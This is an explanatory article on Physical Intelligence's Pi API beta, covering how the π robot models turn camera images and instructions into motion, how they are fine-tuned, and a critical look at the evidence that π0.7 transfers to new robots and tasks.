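# The Physical Intelligence API beta: renting a robot foundation model

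## What Physical Intelligence launched in October 2026

The Pi API is a cloud service for people who build or deploy robots. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains AI models to control robots, announced it on 13 October 2026. Through the service an outside developer can adapt one of the company's models to a robot of their own and then let that model steer the robot over the internet. It is a beta, a test release that the provider may still change, and developers have to join a waitlist to get it. (Pi, the chatbot from the company Inflection, is unrelated.)

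Physical Intelligence's announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), describes the process. The developer uploads data from the robot, mainly recordings of the task done successfully. They then start a training run that adapts a π model to this data (the company's models have names such as π0 and π0.7). The training happens on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. The adapted model then runs behind a "hosted gateway", an internet address. The robot's software sends sensor data to this address and receives the next movements. The developer watches where the robot fails, collects more data on those moments and repeats the process.

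Physical Intelligence arrived at this cycle by working closely with companies that use robots for very different jobs. The problems included an inside-out garment, an ingredient that would not stay in its scoop, and a manufacturing part that landed in the wrong position. The solution was much the same each time: record demonstrations, train, test on the real robot, and use the failures to choose what to record next. With the API, developers can run that cycle without the company's engineers working alongside them.

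A well-equipped laboratory could already do something similar itself. In February 2025 the company published π0's code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The download, openpi, now also covers the later π0.5. Physical Intelligence included several ready-trained versions and example code for connecting other robots. But users had to manage the computing hardware, training software and data handling themselves, and the company concedes that these are hard in their own right. Wang Lu wrote a long article on the launch for the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* ("Has robotics found its OpenAI?"), published on 24 October. Wang compares what developers used to get to a rough blank, which they had to finish, install and test themselves.

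One of Wang's interviewees, a senior robotics engineer who goes by Gashero, was less impressed. To him, the service looks more like AI infrastructure than a robot brain for sale. That seems a fair description for developers who are content with π0.5, since the model is free and only the infrastructure around it is new. It fits less well for developers who want the company's latest model, which the service also offers.

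### The company

Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, founded Physical Intelligence in 2024 (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Karol Hausman, formerly of DeepMind, is chief executive, and Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor, is chief scientist. The other founders include Chelsea Finn of Stanford and Lachy Groom, a former executive at the payments company Stripe. 钛媒体 also lists three engineers among the founders: Brian Ichter, a main author of SayCan, an early project that connected language models to robots; Quan Vuong, who works on learning across different robots; and Adnan Esmail, who developed hardware products at Tesla and the defence company Anduril.

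Physical Intelligence makes no robots. Its homepage gives its aim as a single model "that will control any robot to do any task". On a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia, Hausman argued that robot hands and bodies have improved for years, and that even a robot with a simple gripper ought to be able to chop vegetables and cook by now, but lacks the intelligence to use its hardware. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells only the intelligence, but the view explains why its first hosted product is a model and a training service.

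### The terms

A robot that folds shirts has to do more than recognise a shirt in a camera image, as MoveTheNeedle.news' company profile *Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out. It also has to make a series of coordinated movements that respond to what the cloth does. The robot's *policy* is the trained model that chooses those movements from what the robot senses at each moment. The *embodiment* is the particular body the policy controls, with its arms, grippers, joints and cameras. A policy that folds well on one embodiment may fail on another whose arms have a shorter reach or whose camera sits at a different angle.

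Policies of this kind learn largely from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a task done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot. Until recently, engineers tended to start over for each new task, writing algorithms for one specific machine, gathering data on it and repeatedly debugging the result, according to *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet GeekPark. A *robot foundation model* is an attempt to do most of that work once. Its maker trains a large model on data from many robots and many tasks, which is called *pre-training*. Others then train it further on data from one robot or one task, which is called *fine-tuning*. Running the trained model to get an output, here the robot's next movements, is called *inference*.

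The π models are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had trained a multimodal language model, which handles pictures as well as text, to generate robot actions directly. Lee compares this to the arrival in 2020 of GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that could translate, answer trivia questions and do much else without separate training for each task. The comparison also gives reason for caution, since by Lee's count OpenAI needed two more years to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, and the field needed a couple more to get to capable software agents.

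Physical Intelligence drew the same parallel when it presented π0 in October 2024. It wrote that users should one day be able to ask a robot for any task the way they now ask a chatbot, and called π0 a first step towards that.

The last term, *API*, is short for application programming interface, which lets a developer's software use a model that runs on the provider's computers. Many apps with AI features use a language model this way instead of containing their own. In a February 2026 essay, Physical Intelligence said robotics had no equivalent. It wrote that developers had no widely known recipe for many of the parts they needed, "let alone an off-the-shelf API". Less than eight months later it was offering one, though it was not the first to do so. According to Li, the Chinese company Dexmal had announced on 9 July a service with cloud-run models, further training and hosting of customised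 models.

A robot API differs from a language-model API more in some parts than in others. Chen Xiangyu, a robotics graduate student and member of a start-up's founding team, told 钛媒体 that the gateway, access control, logs and billing resemble those of any language-model service. He sees the difficulty in the model, which has to keep working after strangers have fine-tuned it on their own data for a different robot body and workplace. Li stresses the burden on users, who, unlike developers connecting a chatbot to a website, need a model that suits their robot's body, copes with the objects and routines of the site, and carries on after a mistake.

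Physical Intelligence has pre-trained the model. The developer provides the robot and the demonstrations, and the Pi API handles fine-tuning and inference.

### Who can use it

The company wrote that it was making its latest models "available", and Dina reported that it had opened them to outside developers. Only developers the company admits can use them. The announcement links to a waitlist, and in late October the homepage still carried a banner inviting visitors to join it. Jiabin, an entrepreneur in Singapore who works on robot applications, told 钛媒体 that developers have to apply for access and first explain what they want to build. This is one person's account, though it is consistent with a waitlist. The press has not reported how the company chooses among applicants, how many it has admitted or how long they wait.

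Two groups of companies got access ahead of the queue. Physical Intelligence works directly with the first group to build a system for each partner's application. The launch post presents six of these partners, including a maker of driverless heavy machinery and a dairy business. The second group got early access to the API so that Physical Intelligence could see whether they would make progress on their own. For this group, the post presents fourteen companies and a hackathon. Ultra, a warehouse-robotics company, is in both groups.

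A success in the first group shows what the models can do when Physical Intelligence helps with the adaptation. A newcomer from the waitlist is in the same position as the second group, but even that group's results call for some caution, because Physical Intelligence chose both the companies and which of their work to show. The applications in the post come from Japan, Switzerland and several places in the United States.

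### What the company left open

Price is the most obvious gap. Jiabin said in October that Physical Intelligence had published none. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, also found no standard price per robot in the beta announcement and no uniform contract, according to its profile *Physical Intelligence*. Sacra expects that a paid version could charge for both fine-tuning the model and running it. Customers would pay for fine-tuning only occasionally, but a robot that works two shifts a day needs inference throughout both. Dream Labs, which opened a competing service the same month, bills by the time the robot works. Without a comparable figure from Physical Intelligence, nobody outside the beta can work out whether a robot on the Pi API would be worth what it costs. Jiabin adds that customers also need a reliable network connection, which is a cost on top of the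 API's price.

The company itself reports that some early deployments had trouble with connectivity. A business that hands control of a machine to a distant computer would normally want a guarantee of uptime and response time. None of Dina, 钛媒体, Sacra and MoveTheNeedle.news reports one. Betas often come without such a guarantee, which is tolerable for an experiment in a workshop but probably not for a production line.

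The same four accounts contain no list of supported robots. In the launch post, Physical Intelligence promises models for "every robot" and gives examples ranging from a wheel loader that fills a dump truck to a two-armed robot that smooths the edges of small parts. The examples show that other unusual machines have worked, but a developer with an unusual gripper or a single camera has to apply to find out whether their own robot is supported.

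These accounts also do not mention a date for general access. MoveTheNeedle.news still described the service as a beta on 9 November, four weeks after the launch.

Physical Intelligence says that the API offers its "latest models" and that the newest one needs less data for fine-tuning and performs better for its partners, but it attaches no version number to these claims. The natural guess is π0.7, the most recent model on the company's homepage. However, π0.7 was released on 16 April 2026, six months before the launch, and the company says that it can update the models behind the API rapidly and plans to keep offering the newest. Most developers will benefit from these updates, but a new base model may behave differently on the same robot, so anyone who has spent weeks fine-tuning and testing on one version would have to test again. Because the version is uncertain and can change, published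 results for π0.7 or any earlier π model are only an approximate guide to what the API delivers.

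## How a π model turns camera images and instructions into motion

The main π models share a basic design. A large network, originally trained on pictures and text, processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network, the *action expert*, uses the result to compute an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements that the robot then carries out. The design is easiest to understand in π0, the simplest version, which dates from October 2024. π0 is now outdated as a product, since Physical Intelligence has replaced or enlarged most of its parts.

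### From camera images to an action chunk

Suppose a two-armed robot with a T-shirt in front of it is told to "fold the shirt". According to *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the model takes in two or three camera images, the text of the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. Because robots have different numbers of joints, π0 always works with lists of 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot in its training data, which has two six-jointed arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down. For a smaller robot, zeros fill the unused places.

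The images and text go into the *backbone*, a vision-language model already trained on material from the web. π0 uses PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The backbone cuts each image into small patches and turns each patch, and each piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then exchange information through *attention*, which calculates how much each vector should take from each of the others. This can link the word "shirt" to the patches that show one.

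Physical Intelligence starts with such a model because robot data is scarce. The web has many captioned pictures but, as the company pointed out when it presented π0, no comparable collection of robot movements. A backbone that can already tell a napkin from a plate has less to learn from the robot data.

A vision-language model outputs text, but a robot arm needs precise numbers many times a second, which the action expert provides. It has about 300 million parameters, bringing π0's total to 3.3 billion, and unlike the backbone, it starts training with random weights. It takes in the joint angles and uses attention to read the backbone's vectors. The backbone cannot read the action expert's vectors, which keeps the backbone's processing close to what it was before it was connected to a robot.

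The model outputs a chunk of 50 future movements. Some of π0's robots take 50 commands a second, so for them a chunk covers one second. These robots carry out only 25 of the movements, which takes half a second, and then the model computes a new chunk from fresh images. Slower arms, which take 20 commands a second, carry out 16 movements, or 0.8 seconds' worth, before the next calculation.

The paper's rate of "up to 50 Hz" is therefore the rate at which the robot receives commands. New camera images influence its movements only about twice a second. If the shirt slips just after a chunk begins, the robot continues the planned movements for up to half a second before it can respond. The calculation took only 73 milliseconds with three cameras on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Real-time chunking, a later method, lets the robot keep moving while the model computes the next chunk.

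### Flow matching

Training the action expert to output a single best chunk, as close as possible to what the human demonstrator did, can fail because people do the same task in different ways. If a cup stands in the way and half the demonstrators reach around it to the left and half to the right, the chunk with the smallest average error goes straight through the cup.

π0 avoids this with *flow matching*, a relative of the diffusion methods behind many image generators. Training works as follows. Take a chunk of true actions A from a demonstration. Draw a chunk of random noise ε of the same size, and pick a number τ between 0 and 1. Then mix the two:

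x = τA + (1−τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture x is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The network receives x, τ and the observation (the images, the instruction and the joint angles). It has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the actions:

A − ε

Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output v and this target. (The π0 paper writes the target as ε − A. Its rule for running the model adds the output to the noise, though, and that only works with A − ε.)

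When the robot is working, there is no A to look up. The model starts from random noise, computes a direction, moves x a small step δ that way, and repeats:

new x = x + δv

π0 takes ten steps with δ = 0.1.

Suppose a chunk is a single number, the true action is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. The direction is then 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. With four steps of δ = 0.25, each step adds 0.3, and x goes from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The mixture formula gives the same points. At τ = 0.25, for example, it gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The network therefore trains on the same kind of partly finished action that it has to complete on the robot.

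Now return to the cup. Let −1 stand for passing it on the left and +1 for passing it on the right, with equally many demonstrations of each, and let the noise follow a standard bell curve. A perfectly trained network would output the average of A − ε over all the training pairs that could have produced the current x. Starting from x = 0.5, four steps look like this:

| τ | Current x | Direction v | x after a step of 0.25 |
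|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.28 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | +0.48 | 0.425 |
| 0.75 | 0.425 | +2.30 | 1.000 |

At first x drifts towards zero, the useless average of the two routes, because pure noise holds no information about which route to take. But x is still positive halfway through, and by then a positive x is much more likely to have come from a demonstration on the right, so x reverses direction and ends at +1. If x started at −0.5, it would end at −1. The random starting point determines the route, and the arm avoids the cup either way. With a real robot, the same thing happens to hundreds of numbers at once. A typical two-armed robot has 14 for each of the 50 movements.

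Ten steps sound expensive, but the images and the instruction stay the same throughout. The backbone processes them once and stores the result, and only the small action expert runs ten times. In π0's timings, all ten passes through the action expert took 27 milliseconds, less than the 32 that the single pass through the backbone needed. (Encoding the images took the other 14.)

### FAST: writing movements as tokens

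A language model can also produce movements without flow matching, by writing them as *tokens*, the units from a fixed vocabulary that it uses for text. RT-2, Google's 2023 model, divided the range of each joint into bins, usually 256, and gave each bin a token.

This works for slow, simple robots. But a two-armed robot that folds shirts at 50 commands a second, with 14 tokens per command, needs 700 tokens for each second of movement. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) also shows that at this rate each position is almost the same as the one before, so a network can get most tokens right by copying the last one, and it learns little else. In a toy task, the researchers trained a small network to draw a smooth curve through four points. The more finely they sampled the curve, the worse the network did, until it only repeated the first value.

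Their remedy, FAST, compresses the movement before the model learns it. It describes one second of each joint's movement as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, as JPEG does with images. It then rounds the size of each wave. Most joints move smoothly, so most of the fast waves round to zero. Finally, it lists the slow waves of all joints first and merges common combinations and runs of zeros into single tokens, using the technique that language models use to merge letters into word pieces. Because of this order, the model predicts the overall shape of the movement before the details, which made the robots' behaviour steadier.

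FAST cuts the number of tokens for shirt folding from 700 to 53, and for clearing a table with one arm from 140 to 28. In tests by Pertsch and colleagues, models that used simple bins made no progress on either task, while models that used FAST learned both. A version of π0 with FAST tokens and no action expert matched the original π0 with a fifth of the computing time for training.

The token version was much slower on the robot, though. It has to produce 30 to 60 tokens one after another, and each token requires a full pass through the language model. Generating one second of movement took about 750 milliseconds, against 100 for the original π0 on the same type of graphics card. Accuracy on tasks with stationary objects did not suffer, but the robots took much longer to complete them. Physical Intelligence (2025) released both versions for download and said that the token version follows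 instructions somewhat better but costs four to five times as much to run. Other researchers have tried to speed up the token version. *FASTer* (2025), for instance, compresses movements further and generates the tokens in blocks.

### Knowledge insulation

By early 2025, Physical Intelligence had one design that trained quickly and another that ran quickly. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues combined the two in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), and also found a flaw in π0 related to how networks learn.

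Training compares a network's output with the right answer and calculates *gradients*, the small changes to each weight that would have reduced the error. In π0, gradients pass from the action expert back into the backbone. But the action expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients are nearly meaningless, and they alter a backbone that was working well. In one example of the damage, Driess and colleagues told a robot running π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of trash instead. The model could still grasp things, but it had become worse at connecting its movements to the words.

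Freezing the backbone to protect it from robot training failed badly, with scores as low as 0%. A backbone trained only on web pages has never had to represent how far a gripper is from the edge of a sleeve, and the action expert cannot use information that the backbone does not supply. The backbone therefore has to learn from robot data, but without training signals from the action expert.

*Knowledge insulation* does this by training the two parts on the same demonstrations in different ways. The backbone learns to predict the movements as FAST tokens, which resembles the text prediction it was built for, while the action expert learns to generate them with flow matching. The action expert can use everything the backbone computes, but its gradients don't change the backbone's weights. The backbone also continues to train on captions, questions about pictures and other web material. On the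 robot, the model skips the action tokens and generates movements with the fast action expert alone.

In a table-clearing test, this recipe learned as fast as the token version, while π0 took 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar score. Each step of the recipe takes about 20% more computing, which is small compared with the reduction in steps. The new model also cleared the table in half the time the token version took.

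The evidence is strong for training speed and somewhat weaker for the other claims. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with a widely used robot arm, the new model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and the token version scored 0.45, each with a margin of error of 0.09, so the ranges overlap. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the new model set records in two categories, but on long tasks it reached 85.8%, against 94.5% for a rival, OpenVLA-OFT. It is also unclear how much of the improvement in following instructions comes from blocking the gradients. When the training included web material, a version without the block also followed instructions well in several of the tests. Driess and colleagues say that their model still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because certain scenes and actions nearly always occur together in the training data. If a robot has only ever cleared the table in front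 of it, for example, the image alone is enough to predict the next action.

### π0 and π0.5

π0 had to show that a single model could control many robots at all. Physical Intelligence trained it on about 10,000 hours of its own robot data, covering seven types of robot and 68 tasks, plus public datasets. The main test came straight after this pre-training, with no fine-tuning. The tasks were to fold a shirt, clear an easy and a hard table, bag groceries and take toast out of a toaster, with ten attempts at each and partial credit for partial success. The company retrained two academic models, OpenVLA and Octo, on the same data for comparison. π0 won every task and was nearly perfect at the shirt and the easy table. It still won when the company cut its training from 700,000 steps to 160,000, no more than the other two had received.

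It is harder to say why π0 did better. OpenVLA was at a disadvantage because it does not produce chunks. A small version of π0, with 470 million parameters and no vision-language backbone, also beat both rivals, so knowledge from the web cannot fully explain the result. The full π0 scored more than twice as high as the small version, but it was also seven times as large, and Black and colleagues concede that they could not separate the effect of size from that of the backbone.

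All these tests took place in settings much like those in the training data. π0.5, released in April 2025, was meant to get robots to work in homes they had never been in. Collecting data in every kind of kitchen is not feasible, so Black, Brown and colleagues (*π0.5*, 2025) recorded only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in real homes and relied on other data for the rest. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from stationary robots, laboratory recordings, web images with questions and captions, and exercises in naming the next step of a task.

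That last kind of exercise is connected to the main change in how the model works. Given "clean the kitchen", π0.5 first generates a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes an action chunk for it. The same network does both. The chunk depends on the smaller instruction and the current observation, not on the original request. Splitting the task this way lets the model learn each step from different data. A web photograph can help it identify the drying rack, and data from a stationary laboratory arm can teach it how to grip a plate. But if the smaller instruction is wrong, the movement will be wrong too, however good the action expert is.

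The main test of π0.5 took place in kitchens and bedrooms of homes that were not in the training data. Given a single general request, the robot carried out jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes, such as putting the dishes in the sink and wiping up a spill. According to the paper, this was the first time a robot trained end to end had done such long and dexterous work in entirely new homes. π0.5 used an early, two-stage form of the insulation recipe. It learned from tokens alone in the first stage, and the action expert was added in the second.

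### π0.6 and memory

π0.6 followed in November 2025, along with π\*0.6, a version that also improves through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The changes to the basic design were mostly in scale and training. The backbone is now Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, and the action expert has grown from 300 to 860 million. The model accepts up to four cameras, and the insulation recipe is part of its training from the start.

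The best-known results for π0.6 come from two businesses. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a laundry robot from Weave ran without human help 92% of the time, and a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour. Both figures are from Physical Intelligence. They are better evidence of usefulness than a laboratory score, but they don't show how much the new design contributed, because neither is a comparison of π0.6 with π0.5 on the same job.

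Up to this point, the models had chosen each chunk from the current images alone. A robot that had just put soap on a plate had no record of having done so unless the soap was visible. In March 2026 Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, in *MEM* (2026), gave π0.6 two kinds of memory. (The name stands for Multi-Scale Embodied Memory.)

The short-term memory is video. Feeding the backbone many past images would make it too slow to control a robot, so MEM changes the image encoder, which processes images before they reach the backbone. In every fourth layer of the encoder, each patch also takes in information from the same patch in earlier images. Comparing every patch with every other patch in every image would take n²K² comparisons, where n is the number of patches and K the number of images. MEM handles space and time separately, so it needs only Kn² + nK². With 1,000 patches and six images, that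 is about 6 million comparisons instead of 36 million. The encoder then discards the old images' patches and passes on only the current ones, which now include information from the earlier images, so the backbone has no more to process than before. During pre-training the memory held six images, one second apart, and Torne and colleagues later extended it to 54 seconds.

The model's long-term memory is a written summary of what has happened so far, for example that it has put a plate in the cabinet and picked up a bowl. The model updates this summary each time it chooses the next small instruction. To create training examples, the researchers had an ordinary language model summarise recorded tasks and drop whatever no longer mattered.

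The model did much worse when it kept a full list of past instructions instead of a summary that leaves some things out. Human demonstrators usually succeed at the first attempt, so the training data rarely contains "pick up the bowl" three times in a row. A robot that keeps missing the bowl produces such a list, so the model must act on a history unlike any in its training data. A summary avoids this because it stays the same until the bowl is in the gripper.

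Torne and colleagues tested the system on two long household jobs: fetching everything for a recipe from the cupboards and fridge of an unfamiliar kitchen, and cleaning up a kitchen, including washing dishes with soap. Over ten attempts per job or recipe, π0.6 struggled without memory and did much better with both the video and the note. Removing either one lowered the score. Without the video, the robot sometimes washed the same plate indefinitely, and without the note it lost track of the recipe or left doors open.

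In a simpler test, a person hid an object in one of four drawers while the robot's cameras were running. Without memory, π0.6 opened the right drawer 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing. With video memory, it could find the object reliably. Memory also helped the robot change its approach after a failure. Once trained further on human corrections, it adjusted its grip height after missing a chopstick, or tried the other side of a fridge door that would not open. The same corrections helped a model without memory much less, because it had no record of what it had just tried.

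Memory did not make the robot worse at difficult tasks that do not need it, which had been a problem in earlier attempts. But the model used video memory noticeably less well when the researchers added it only in the last stage of training, to a π0.6 that had learned without it, than when they included it from the beginning. Developers therefore have a reason to start from a model that already has memory, since a modest amount of fine-tuning data is unlikely to make up for its absence.

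π0.7 is the only model that Physical Intelligence has published since then: on 28 October the company's own list of publications showed no newer one. With about 5 billion parameters, π0.7 keeps the action expert, the insulated training and the video memory, and Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, add more detailed prompts, which can include a picture of the intended result. Unless the API runs on an unpublished design of a different kind, its model computes movements in the way described here.

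## How far one model carries over to new robots and tasks

Physical Intelligence's promise of models "for every robot" depends on how far a model's skills carry over to other robots and tasks. The best published evidence is the π0.7 paper from April 2026. The company designed, ran and scored the experiments itself.

"Transfer" can mean doing a new task on a robot the model knows, doing a known task on a new robot, or both at once, as when a customer brings an unusual machine and an unusual job. "New robot" can also mean less than a customer might expect. Ai and colleagues write in their release post that π0.7 lets a new robot fold laundry, but they mean a robot with no laundry data. The model had already trained on the same robot doing other things.

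| What is new to the model | Example | Tested in the π0.7 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| The task | A familiar mobile robot loads an air fryer | Yes |
| The pairing of a familiar task with a familiar robot | Two industrial arms fold shirts | Yes |
| The robot | An arm absent from all training data does a familiar task | No |
| The task and the robot | A customer's own machine does the customer's own job | No |

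### What the prompts contain

Earlier π models received a task description and, from π0.5 on, the next small step. π0.7's training examples can include much more. For a recording of a robot peeling vegetables, the prompt might contain the task, the current step ("pick up the peeler"), the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the robot is making a mistake at that moment. It also indicates whether the movements are given as joint angles or gripper positions. Human annotators assign the scores and mark the mistakes.

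Without such labels, careless recordings make the model worse. If some operators fold a shirt quickly and neatly while others fumble, the model learns a mixture of the two. With the labels, it learns which movements go with which score, so the prompt can always specify the good ones. In the experiments, the prompt specified quality 5, no mistakes and a duration that only 15% of the recordings had beaten.

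To test the labels, Ai and colleagues ranked their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and quality. They then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on the full set, each time with and without labels. Results kept improving as worse recordings were added with labels, but adding data without labels could make the model worse. Physical Intelligence could therefore train π0.7 on material that laboratories often filter out, including failed demonstrations and recordings of its older models.

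During training, the researchers left out parts of the prompt at random, so π0.7 also works with an incomplete one. This makes it possible to strengthen the effect of the labels. At each step of the flow-matching calculation, the network computes one direction with the labels, v₁, and one without them, v₀. It then uses

v = v₁ + β(v₁ − v₀)

The paper sets β between 1.3 and 2.2. With β = 1.7, for example, directions of 1.0 and 0.8 combine to give 1.34. This pushes the movement further towards whatever distinguishes a fast, clean attempt from an average one.

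The prompt can also include *subgoal images*, which show how the scene should look from the robot's cameras a few seconds later. A picture can show how to grip the handle, for example, which the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify. A second model, called a *world model*, generates these pictures while the robot works. It is based on BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter image generator, and learned from robot data, web material and videos of people. It generates new pictures whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. Each set takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, a type of data-centre graphics card, while π0.7 itself needs only one. Several of the best results in the paper depend on these pictures, so they are results for the two models together.

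### One model against the specialists

Physical Intelligence had previously used reinforcement learning to train a separate version of π\*0.6 for each of several difficult jobs. Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with these specialists on four of them: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making a double espresso and assembling a cardboard box. They report that π0.7 was competitive on all four and completed more button-up shirts and boxes per hour than the specialists. It also came close to specialists based on the ordinary π0.6 at jobs such as slicing a zucchini and replacing a bin bag. They do not give the number of attempts in the text.

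This is good news for customers, who can start from one model that has many skills without being mediocre at each. It isn't evidence of transfer, though, because all these tasks were in the training data. π0.7 learned them largely from the π\*0.6 specialists it was compared with, through recordings they had produced during their own training. When all recordings of models at work were removed from the data, π0.7 did worse on all four jobs.

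### Folding shirts with industrial arms

Most of the company's folding data came from a small robot with two light arms. For the main transfer test, π0.7 had to fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, an industrial model for which the company had no laundry data. These arms are longer and much heavier, stand on either side of the table instead of along one edge, and take 20 commands a second instead of 50. According to Ai and colleagues, the training set did include this pair, but it was one of the most underrepresented robots.

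π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts, with the help of subgoal images. Each attempt began with the shirt flat on the table. To count as a success, it had to earn all six points, three for making the folds and three for the neatness of the result. The model did not simply copy the movements from the small robot. Operators of that robot often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 gripped it vertically, which suits the larger arms better.

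For comparison, Ai and colleagues had ten of their most experienced operators steer the UR5e arms through the same task. The operators had an average of 375 hours of practice at steering robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, which the paper calls comparable. (No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.)

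The comparison is weaker than the nearly identical success rates suggest. The paper doesn't report how many attempts the robot made. If it was also 30, the robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The average scores also differ more than the success rates do, with π0.7 earning 85.6% of the points and the operators 90.9%. A success earns every point, so the model must have earned only about 28% of the points in its failed attempts, against about 53% for the operators, which means its failures left the shirt further from folded. The operators were also new to the task on this robot and would probably have improved with practice.

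Other experiments show that the difficulty of transfer depends on how different the robots are. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 could all set a table on a robot that had supplied no data for the task, when several other kinds of robot had supplied some. When the only data on putting a pouch in a backpack or stacking plastic containers came from the UR5e pair, π0.5 did badly on the small robot, while π0.6 and π0.7 still did well. The robots differed most in a task of putting shirts into a paper bag. The training data showed the small robot holding the bag open with one arm and filling it with the other, but the test robot was a single UR5e arm. π0.7 clearly beat both older models on this task. It lowered the shirts in from above, which the longer arm could do without a second arm to hold the bag.

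This kind of transfer could save a factory a lot of work. Heavy industrial arms are awkward to steer, so demonstrations on them are expensive. If the folding result holds for other jobs, a company could record demonstrations on a cheap, light robot and use the skill on a heavy one.

### New tasks and the air fryer

π0.7 could do some short tasks for which the company had collected no data, including pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, spinning a desk fan and wiping a pair of headphones. This seems to be largely because its training data was varied. On some of these tasks, Ai and colleagues compared two versions trained on equal amounts of data, one without the most varied 20% of the data and the other without a random 20%. The first did much worse.

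π0.7 could not complete longer tasks from a single instruction. Told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a mobile robot running the model made a few false starts and did only part of the job. The researchers then tried *coaching*, in which a person gives a series of small instructions, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". With coaching, π0.7 did much better, and it also beat the earlier models at emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel. Sergey Levine said in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that the model can't make toast on request, but tends to work well when someone walks it through the steps.

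Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, told BusinessGhana that the success rate in an early air fryer experiment rose from 5% to 95%. She attributed the jump to about half an hour spent improving how the team explained the task to the model. These figures are not in the paper. The BusinessGhana report does not say how many attempts lay behind either percentage, and it does not present the two as results without and with coaching. The anecdote does show how much the wording can matter, so when a developer's robot fails almost every time, the cause may be the prompt rather than the model.

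Coaching also produces training data. The researchers used the recorded instructions to train a high-level policy that replaces the coach by giving π0.7 its next step. This taught the robot without anyone having to steer its arms, and on five tasks it did about as well alone as it had with a live coach.

All of this depends on the model following instructions, which earlier π models often failed to do when a scene strongly suggested a different action. Ai and colleagues tested this by reversing a task from the training data, in which robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. π0.7 had to do the opposite with twelve objects, and it did far better than its predecessors. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge after seeing only the reverse, but it needed the subgoal images to do so.

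### Doubts about what counts as unseen

The air fryer may have been less new to the model than it first appears. The company searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with material from the public DROID dataset. Ai and colleagues say these episodes look quite different from what the mobile robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees about the DROID clip, in which the arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, a task with nearly the same structure as loading a sweet potato. The Decoder compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where test questions appear in the training text and a model may repeat an answer from its training instead of working it out.

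The objection is a good one, but π0.7 would still have done something useful if it learned the task from that clip. The clip shows a different robot's arm handling a different object, so the model would have carried a known task over to another robot. The demonstration would then be much weaker evidence that the model can invent a procedure nobody has shown it.

Ai and colleagues concede that, with so much varied data, it is hard to say which tasks are truly unseen, since a related skill may appear under another label or as part of another job. They did exclude recordings of earlier models attempting the tasks used to test generalisation. They also argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the practical benefit is the same whether or not a task is truly unseen. That is fair for customers whose tasks resemble something in the training data, but it doesn't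 help those whose tasks have nothing similar there. Outsiders cannot check whether a task has a close match, because they cannot search the company's data.

Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the experiments, because the company's free download does not include π0.7. Neither The Decoder nor BusinessGhana mentions an independent test. The paper mostly compares π0.7 with the company's own earlier models, partly because robotics has few standard benchmarks, as the company's researchers acknowledged in April. A win over π0.6 is therefore weak evidence of how π0.7 compares with other current models. Some rankings now exist. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general-purpose language models hold the top two places in an index of robot-control tests, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

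### Why the service still needs fine-tuning

According to Ai and colleagues, success rates are often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60 to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. A 70% success rate on a task that nobody trained the robot for is remarkable in a laboratory, but in a laundry a person would still have to step in for three of every ten shirts.

This gap is the reason to sell fine-tuning. The pre-trained model already has some ability to grip cloth or open a drawer, so customers don't start from nothing, but they still need to upload demonstrations to teach it their particular robot and job. Physical Intelligence's launch post presents its models as a way to reduce the data and effort that a new task, environment or robot requires. Li says of the industry that some models can now move between robot bodies and adapt to new tasks within a certain range.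 Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) goes further and claims that its model can control two-armed robots it has never seen, on new tasks, without fine-tuning.

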